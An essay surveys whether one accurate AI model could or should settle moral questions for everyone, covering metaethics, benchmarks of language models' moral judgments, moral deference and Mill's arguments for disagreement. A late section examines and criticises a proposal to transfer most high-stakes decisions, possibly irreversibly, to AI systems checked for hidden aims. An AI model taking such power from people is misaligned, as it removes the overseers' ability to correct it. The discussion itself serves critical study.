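A hospital can check a model's diagnoses by ordering a biopsy or waiting to see how patients do. No such test can show whether the hospital was right to give its only donor kidney to a 30-year-old instead of a 60-year-old who had waited two years longer. Doctors could estimate how many years of life each choice would save, but people who agree on those estimates can still disagree about who should get the kidney.

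Replacing many decision-makers with one accurate model makes sense only if answers can be correct, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes a moral answer correct. An accurate model would make other decision-makers redundant under some of the philosophers' views but not under others.

### What each view counts as a right answer

Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If a kidney should go to the younger of two patients, a whole society that believes otherwise is wrong. The right answer may vary with the patients' circumstances, but two judges who disagree about the same case can't both be right. On this view, accuracy means the same in ethics as in medicine, and if a model were right often enough, other judges would have almost nothing to correct.

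In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This imaginary judge knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, and is impartial. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) classes the theory as dispositional, because rightness depends on how such an observer would react, and as absolutist, because the standard is the same for everyone. An accurate model would predict the observer's reaction. If all ideal observers would react alike, that model could replace other judges, just as under realism. But two ideal observers might know the same facts and still give different weight to youth and waiting time. An accurate model would then have to predict both reactions, and one that always favoured the younger patient would be incomplete.

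Constructivists hold that the correct principles are those people would accept under suitable conditions, for instance if nobody knew whether they would be the younger patient or the older one. Here too, the result may be one principle or several. Some versions of constructivism also require real people to take part. Similarly, voters accept an election result partly because they cast the votes, so a model that predicted every election perfectly wouldn't make elections unnecessary. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, distinguish two reasons for accepting an AI system's decision: it is probably morally correct, or it has democratic legitimacy, which accuracy can't provide.

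According to moral relativism, an answer is right or wrong only by the standards of some society or group. A single model could give each society the right answer if it knew every society's standards, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Relativism can also make accuracy too easy. If everyone in a country adopted a model's opinions, those opinions would become the country's standards, and the model would be right whatever it answered.

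Value pluralists think that several answers can be good without any of them being best. Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. By Joseph Raz's test, two options are incomparable if neither is better and slightly improving one still doesn't make it better than the other. A student torn between music and law may find that a slightly higher salary in law doesn't make it the better choice, though it would if the two careers were equally good.

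Suppose law and music are both good careers for each of 1,000 students, and a model advises all of them to study law. The model has made no mistakes, but if the students follow its advice, none of them will become musicians. The instrumental case for diversity still holds here, even though the model is perfectly accurate, because other advisers could suggest other good answers. But a single model could also do this by describing both careers and letting each student choose. Pluralism therefore gives a reason not to steer everyone toward the same choice, but not necessarily a reason to use several models.

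Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that plural and conflicting values also make ethics harder for models to learn. A model can use truths it has learned to work out others only where they fit together neatly. Where they don't, Queloz concludes, people must do more of the practical thinking themselves.

Some philosophers deny that ethics contains any objective truth for a model to discover. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, reply that people can still rank subjective judgments, as they do in film criticism. A model might then rank above other judges because it knows more of the facts and gives more coherent reasons. But this wouldn't make the other judges redundant, just as one excellent film critic doesn't make all other reviews pointless.

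### When most judges are wrong

Even if moral questions have right answers, a large group may not find them. Condorcet's jury theorem favours large groups only if each member is right more often than not. Suppose that on some kind of moral question, each judge is right only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 independent judges is then right about 2% of the time. Anyone who knew this could do the opposite of what the majority recommended and be right 98% of the time. We can sometimes learn from past results that a group is usually wrong about factual questions, but we have no such results for disputed moral questions.

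Schuster and Kilov examine the hope that AI could learn from people's judgments of easy moral cases and then do better than people on hard ones. Similarly, a facial recognition system that has learned from clear photographs of Barack Obama can recognise him in blurred ones, and researchers can check because they know who is in the picture. But if the people who labelled the photographs didn't know Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, the system may not recognise him even in a clear one. A hard moral case may resemble a blurred picture of Obama or a picture of Rudd, and developers have no independent way to tell which. For example, most people might wrongly think that self-driving cars should endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. Collecting more judgments from the same people would only reinforce the mistake.

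Slavery shows how long a shared moral error can last. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it. The Quaker meetings that received the protest set it aside, and the main meeting in the region didn't forbid its members to own slaves until 1776.

Suppose 101 free colonists had voted on whether slavery was wrong, each with an independent 40% chance of answering correctly. The majority would almost certainly have been wrong. Replacing 40 of them with people from another slave-owning country wouldn't have helped if the newcomers were wrong just as often, even for different reasons. If the 40 newcomers had instead been enslaved people who answered correctly 95% of the time, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. This more diverse panel does better because its new members are better judges of the question. Its members' average accuracy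 is 62%, and 101 independent judges who were each right 62% of the time would do about as well.

Diversity also helped because opponents of slavery didn't have to win everywhere at once. Vermont prohibited adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, long before the southern states gave up slavery. If every legislature had followed one model trained on the prevailing opinions of the time, these early exceptions might never have happened.

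A model that was right about slavery would have done even better, provided everyone followed it. The example therefore supports both better judges and diversity, but it supports diversity mainly because people couldn't agree on who the better judges were. In 1688, a correct model would have contradicted most of the people slave owners trusted, and the owners would probably have concluded that the model was faulty.

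### Would fully rational people agree?

Almost everyone now condemns slavery, and some philosophers see such changes as evidence that moral argument leads towards a single set of answers. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we can have some confidence that fully rational people would come to desire the same things. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but discoverable by reasoning alone. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this appeal to the past the Historical Thesis. If Smith is right, one accurate model could in principle answer moral questions for everyone.

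In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people would agree on moral questions if they had enough education, information and time to think. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think many disagreements persist even when people have more of all three, so they would treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. They want many specialised systems rather than one model for everyone, with each community helping to shape the rules for the systems it uses.

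The evidence on both sides is weak. People who still disagree after a good education are not fully rational, so their disagreement doesn't show that fully rational people would disagree. And people can come to agree for reasons other than argument. British warships helped suppress the Atlantic slave trade, a civil war ended slavery in the American South, and later generations grew up under the new laws. Their agreement that slavery was wrong doesn't show that reasoning alone would have persuaded the slave owners.

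A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by arguing that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent sets of desires as among fully coherent sets of beliefs that rest on reasoning alone. Mathematics is the obvious example of such beliefs, and mathematicians who disagree can usually find a faulty step in someone's proof. But if one person cares most about liberty and another about equality, both may be consistent and well informed, and it is unclear what mistake further reasoning would correct. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999) argues that Smith had not justified his confidence in convergence.

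In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how reason can criticise our most basic desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. He has suggested that an ideal agent might necessarily have certain desires, such as a desire not to interfere with people's ability to understand the world and achieve their aims. Agreement on that desire would rule out slavery, but it might not settle who should get the kidney. One accurate model might therefore answer some moral questions for everyone, while others have no single answer.

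Leibo and colleagues also object to a universal model on practical grounds. A model with no information about whether it is helping a comedian or a company's customers has to give answers bland enough for the stricter setting. But they acknowledge that much of this problem comes from missing context. A single model given more detail about each user's situation could vary its answers, though any mistakes it made about ethics in general would still affect everyone.

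### The missing answer key

Smith's convergence is among fully rational people, but developers can compare a model's answers only with those of actual people. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Three quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of an expert or of people recruited online. Only 15% tested whether the verdicts were reasonable, a standard that more than one answer can meet.

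Neither expert nor popular opinion measures moral truth. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that we can't infer what we ought to do just from what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest that we can recognise moral experts by how often they answer moral questions correctly, but this requires knowing the correct answers already. Choosing experts is also difficult when they disagree. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a single ethicist how to advise on medical dilemmas and couldn't learn from two who gave conflicting answers.

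A model's agreement with the majority can differ greatly from its accuracy, as can a score from a fallible AI grader. Suppose the majority is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no moral questions, and a model agrees with the majority on 89%. The model's accuracy could be as low as 79%, if it is wrong every time it disagrees, or as high as 99%, if it disagrees on every question the majority got wrong.

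*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and several AI models answered 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. The paper uses the majority's answer as a practical comparison and stresses that it isn't moral truth.

Majority answers can also leave out the views of the people who know most about a question. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give the example of hate speech, where people's experience affects what they recognise as hateful. If developers keep only the majority's label, they train the model without the labels of a better-informed minority. Using models from several companies may help, but only if the companies consulted different groups of people.

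Developers can still find some mistakes without knowing the right answers. Schuster and Kilov report that Delphi, a model trained on a large number of people's moral judgments, called genocide wrong but "okay" if it created jobs. At least one of those answers must be wrong. Suppose researchers ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and it contradicts itself on ten. If each question has one right answer, at least ten of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because the model may also have given the same wrong answer to both wordings of other questions.

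Models' moral answers can be unstable. In a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply in their own words. They distinguish giving acceptable answers from giving them for morally relevant reasons. They propose changing details that should matter and details that shouldn't, to see which affect a model's answer. This could show whether a model responds to the right considerations, but researchers would still have to decide which considerations are relevant.

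### How people rate models' moral advice

Other researchers have asked people to judge the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants compared his advice with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of choices. Among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, the figure was 55.5%, but too few took part to rule out chance.

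In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% said before seeing any advice that they would rather hear from a human expert. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% of choices favoured the human's, compared with 46.3% when the sources were hidden. The advice was the same in both conditions, so the labels seem to affect how useful people find it.

Some raters have also judged correctness directly. According to Scientific American's report on an early version of *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. But advice can seem more correct because it is better written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier study, in which people preferred GPT-4's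 moral explanations to those of university students. And if most raters share a moral error, they will give lower marks to an adviser who avoids it.

### How varied models' moral judgments are

Models' moral judgments vary less than people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each dilemma, it compared the percentage of people who judged the behaviour acceptable with the percentage of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two were close when nearly everyone agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, they differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Mixing answers from several models only reduced the difference to about 30 points.

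The models' reasons were less varied too. The ten values they mentioned most made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Machidon and colleagues found a similar pattern when people and models chose from a list of moral principles to explain why an action was wrong. They measured overlap as the number of principles two judges both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The average was 0.42 for pairs of people and 0.69 for pairs of leading models. Someone who asks a second leading model for moral advice may therefore get much the same reasons.

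Whether this uniformity is a fault depends on what makes a moral answer correct. Suppose some behaviour really is acceptable, but only 55% of people think so. A perfect model would call it acceptable every time, which would be a 45-point difference on Russo and colleagues' measure. A moral realist therefore can't treat the difference as a measure of error. A pluralist has more reason to worry, because a model that relies on the same few values may overlook considerations that support other good choices.

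A single model can offer more variety if its users ask for it. Russo and colleagues gave models different sets of values that people had used in similar dilemmas. This brought the models' judgments 64.3% closer to people's by the study's measure and made the values in the models' explanations 13.1% more diverse. The models' usual uniformity therefore depends partly on how people use them, and also on which model they choose. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) found that chatbots varied substantially in how pluralistic they were, with Gemini 1.5 Pro the most pluralistic of those tested and ChatGPT 4o the least.

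*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and found that larger and more capable models differed more from the average person. The study used few questions and few responses from each model, so the trend is uncertain. If it is real, a relativist who takes American opinion as the standard would say the models are becoming less accurate. A realist couldn't tell whether they were becoming more or less accurate without first knowing where the average American is wrong.

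## Should everyone defer to a model that was reliably right about morality?

Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that a model reliably gives them. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines such a model as a phone app. People could use Google Morals to find out whether it is wrong to eat meat as easily as they use Google Maps to find a restaurant. Relying on the map seems reasonable, but Howell and many other philosophers think there would be something wrong with relying on the moral app, even if everyone knew that its answers were right. If they are right, people have a reason to keep making their own moral judgments regardless of how often models err.

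The objection is to moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone or something else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. A user who reads the app's explanation and understands for herself why eating meat is wrong is no longer deferring. Howell also sees little wrong with asking the app how much animals suffer, since that is a question of fact. He is more troubled by users who ask it to weigh values they already hold, and most by those who ask it what to value.

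### What the app's users might lack

One objection is that people who defer know what is right without understanding why. Howell describes the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. Someone who has only learned from an app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason may not know whether it is also wrong to hurt animals that have no concept of themselves.

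While the app works, this user can ask it the next question too, so the practical loss is small. Hills is more concerned about the kind of person the user becomes. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't merely have access to one.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with deferring to the app. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly and can explain any conclusion, but has no moral intuitions and must ask the app whether needless pain is bad. Ursula is very bad at explaining her reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it. Ursula seems the better person, although Urkel has more of the abilities on Hills's list. Howell explains that virtue combines beliefs with feelings, motives and intuitions, while the app supplies only beliefs. A user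 who learns from it that she ought to give to the poor may give but resent it.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, replies that we don't normally insist on either understanding or feeling. People trust gut reactions they can't explain and condemn distant atrocities without being upset, and nobody thinks they formed those judgments improperly. Deference seems to bother us because the understanding or the feeling belongs to someone else.

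Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treats this unease as a problem for anyone who believes in moral facts. If such facts exist, some people presumably know more of them than others, and asking those people should be as ordinary as asking a doctor. The unease might come from the difficulty, described earlier, of identifying moral experts without an answer key, though Howell points out that we could test an adviser on questions we can answer and then trust it on others. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that moral advisers are usually no better placed to judge than we are. Neither explanation gives a reason to avoid Google Morals, which is assumed to be better than its users and known to be so. If either is correct, the unease should fade as people learn how accurate the app is.

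### The case for deferring

Fileva describes how Paulina Sliwa explains the unease away. Sliwa argues that someone who has to ask whether it is wrong to burn cats for fun is alarming because they don't know something so basic, as an adult who has to ask what two plus two makes would be. On this view, asking about a hard moral question doesn't show that someone lacks basic knowledge.

*A Plea for Moral Deference* (Sreenivasan, 2015) gives the example of a host whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host has a small flat and a baby, and can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. His friend Gina, who he knows is a model of generosity, says that a bed at another friend's place would be fine. The host could accept her answer simply because she is reliable about such things, and Sreenivasan sees no good objection to that. He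 adds that children ought to defer to their elders, who have learned more, and that this gap doesn't vanish on the day a child comes of age, so some adults must know more about morality than others.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong, so we must sometimes defer to a moral expert. Suppose a transplant committee decides 100 hard cases a year and gets 80 right, while a model would get 99 right. If the committee relies on its own judgment, its members exercise their moral understanding, but they wrong 19 more patients a year. It is hard to see how they could justify that to the patients.

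Howell would probably not ask people to refuse the model's answers. He thinks that people should often defer, and that any shortcoming is in the person who needs to defer rather than in the act of deferring. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues against Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony wouldn't improve anyone's understanding. The committee could follow the model's answer and then try to work out why it was right. Where a mistake would do little harm, as with the visiting cousin, people could try to answer for themselves before they consult the app. The objections about character are therefore better reasons to use an accurate model carefully than to refuse its answers.

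### What changes when everyone defers

These objections are about individuals. A million people who use the app may all lack understanding or fitting feelings, but each loses no more than a single user would. Fileva thinks our unease really comes from a concern about society as a whole. In her view, Western societies expect every capable adult to help steer the community in the right direction by contributing arguments and intuitions, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. This is why it is odd to let a friend work out for you whether a war is just, even though it is fine to let them work out the tip.

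Fileva notes that some traditional and religious societies don't share this commitment, so she also gives reasons for preferring it. A moral authority may be selfish, and even a wise one may overlook perspectives that other people would notice. Consulting everyone therefore gives a society a better chance of finding the truth. But this argument is about accuracy, so it no longer holds if the authority is a model that takes every perspective into account.

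Her other reason is dignity. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens looks back on years of trusting an employer whose judgment proved badly misguided, and reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. This reason could hold even if the model were always right, but the example doesn't show that. Stevens regrets his trust after finding out that his employer was wrong, and he might have felt grateful if his employer had been wise.

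### Mill's arguments for disagreement

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of disagreement in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He was arguing against suppressing opinions, and people who choose to defer to an AI model suppress nobody. But several of his arguments are about what people lose when nobody around them disagrees, whatever the cause.

Mill first argues that an opinion the authorities silence may be true, and that they can deny this only by assuming they are infallible. He gives the example of Marcus Aurelius, among the wisest of Roman emperors, who nevertheless persecuted Christians. This argument weakens as a model becomes more accurate, because people who disagree with a model that is wrong about one moral question in 1,000 will rarely be right. It still has some force, however, since Mill also thinks we can trust an opinion only if others have been free to refute it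 and have failed. Google Morals is assumed to be accurate, but a real model would have to survive criticism before we could trust it.

He then argues that even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that the prevailing opinion rarely contains all of it, so each side in a dispute can supply what the other lacks. A more accurate model weakens this argument too, provided that its answers are complete as well as correct. A model's answer might be right that the younger of two patients should get a kidney but leave out that the hospital owes the older one an explanation. Someone who had argued for the older patient would be more likely to think of that.

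Mill's next argument applies even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth. People who never have to defend it against opposing arguments will hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of the grounds for it. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this argument and may strengthen it, since people have less reason to argue with a more reliable model. Mill exempts mathematics, because there all the argument is on one side. If moral questions turned out to be like that, people would lose less by never hearing the opposing case.

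Finally, Mill argues that an unchallenged belief loses its meaning and its influence on conduct. His example is Christians who sincerely profess that the poor are blessed but live much like everyone else of their class. This resembles Howell's worry about beliefs that come without motives, and a model's accuracy doesn't remove it either. But Mill may exaggerate how much conviction depends on dispute. Hardly anyone defends torturing children, yet that doesn't seem to weaken our horror of it.

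The two surviving arguments are reasons for people to argue, not to act on different answers. A hospital could follow one accurate model in every case while its staff debated each decision. Mill expected more and more questions to be settled as humanity improved. He regretted the loss of real opponents and wanted teachers to find a substitute, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues.

### Lives that have to be tried

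In chapter 3, Mill extends his case from opinions to ways of life, and says there should be different "experiments of living" while people remain imperfect. An accurate model might seem to make these experiments unnecessary. Mill also says that a man can't get a coat that fits unless it is made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. A model with enough information about someone might be able to work out what life would suit them.

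Whether a model could tell which life suits someone depends on why it suits them. Suppose Ana would be happier as a nurse than as an accountant because of traits she already has. A model could predict this from the experience of similar people, but only because some of them had tried nursing. If everyone followed a model that recommended only familiar ways of life, people would stop producing evidence about new ones, as happened with the hospitals that gave up on an untried treatment. The model could avoid this by suggesting that some people try something new, so a society could have many experiments in living while relying on a single adviser.

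Suppose that Ana would come to love whichever career she chose, and would afterwards be glad she hadn't chosen the other. Even if the model predicted both outcomes perfectly, it couldn't determine which career was better for her, because nothing would make one better until she had lived it. Mill would add that choosing is valuable in itself. He grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using their own judgment, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. If he is right, Ana would lose something valuable if an adviser chose for her, even if it chose well.

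This argument covers only part of morality. Ana can find out whether nursing suits her by trying it, but nobody needs to try owning slaves to find out whether slavery is wrong. On questions about what people owe each other, a wrong answer harms someone other than the person experimenting.

### Handing decisions over to escape moral error

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions in place of people. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs, such as cruel discrimination and unnecessary wars, so the essay argues that ours is probably committing some too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that neglecting the suffering of wild animals may be one of them, and expects people to neglect conscious digital minds in future. The essay also argues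 that AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

The essay argues that advice alone wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore the advice they most needed. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. The essay compares letting people overrule a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

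Bentham's Bulldog proposes deferring only to a future AI, once developers have strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, reasons well about philosophy, has stable preferences, would change its values for good reasons, and has already handled less important decisions well. If there were moral truths, the AI would pursue them. If not, it would seek a compromise, weighting each moral theory by the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. People might also keep control of the solar system and let AI decide how to use the rest of space.

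This proposal avoids some of the objections to Google Morals, because people can let an AI decide without adopting its beliefs. A citizen who thinks the AI is wrong about wild animals can keep that belief, just as she can obey a law she voted against. But she may also stop thinking about such questions. Fileva thinks two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* fail to do their part when they don't ask whether the king's war is just, because they believe their obedience would clear them of blame if it weren't.

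Testing an AI's moral judgment is a bigger problem. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI reasons better than the best people, and wants it to hold some views that people don't. But philosophers can share the errors of their time, and might reject a correct model just as slave owners probably would have. The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out that we know he plays better chess because he wins.

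The essay suggests transferring power only if leading models from several companies agree on the plan, to stop a company or government from building an AI for its own benefit. This makes diversity a safeguard again, but only to the extent that the models' errors differ. Leading models make similar errors and give similar moral reasons, which suggests that the safeguard would be weaker than it sounds.

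The essay compares the transfer of power to electing representatives, who also decide on others' behalf, but voters can remove their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early transfer to include some legal process that would let people take power back. People could use that process to undo decisions that had corrected their moral errors. Without it, an AI's error could last indefinitely. The more certain we are that the AI is right, the less the danger of a lasting error matters, so the proposal depends on a degree of certainty that nobody yet knows how to reach.

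### How people respond to AI moral advice

People already give weight to moral advice from AI, though not because it has proved reliable. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to unselfish.

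In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether an AI adviser's record changed how much it influenced people. Before receiving advice on a dilemma, the 490 participants asked the adviser for help with other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates, for example, to try daily interpretive dance. These participants rated the adviser far lower than the others did, but when it gave them sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, it influenced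 them about as much as the good adviser influenced the rest.

In the third experiment, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel undervalued. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

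Another possible explanation is that a bare recommendation was enough to make participants think of the reason themselves, since everyone can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200. Good reasons might add more when they are harder to see. Judging by the figures, good reasons may also have added around 3 points here, an effect too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes that people will defer only to accurate models, because participants followed the adviser even though they had just seen it fail.

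### A model that explains itself and invites disagreement

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that better design could avoid much of what critics dislike about moral deference. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her knowledge depends on his reliability, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. The paper recommends moral advisers that work in the second way, by questioning users instead of giving verdicts. People who follow unexplained advice may lose their moral skills, much as doctors may lose diagnostic ones.

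Such an adviser could give users the understanding that Hills values, and perhaps some of the feelings and motives that Howell finds missing, but only if they engage with it. In the third experiment, people who received good reasons were the most likely to say the advice made them rethink, but their answers didn't change significantly more than those of people who received none. Reading an explanation can apparently feel like thinking a question through. A better test, following Hills's list, would be whether users could judge a similar case without help.

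Leaving the answer to users also reduces accuracy somewhat. If the transplant committee reached the right answer in 90 of its 100 cases after such a discussion, ten patients would still be wronged, compared with one if it followed the model. Some right answers may rest on reasoning that no person can follow. In those cases, people could only defer or accept a greater risk of doing wrong.

A model could also generate arguments against its own conclusions, which would provide part of what Mill wanted. But he thought students should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, because teachers who only report such arguments rarely do them justice. A capable model might present these arguments better than the people who believe them could, but a user who knows that the model is almost always right may find it hard to take arguments against its conclusions seriously.

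Fileva's concern is harder to address through the model's design, because it is about who takes part in governing. If citizens could raise any objection but none changed the model's decisions, they would be consulted but would not govern. Letting them vote down its recommendations would preserve their part in governing, but they could then make the moral mistakes that Bentham's Bulldog hopes to prevent.
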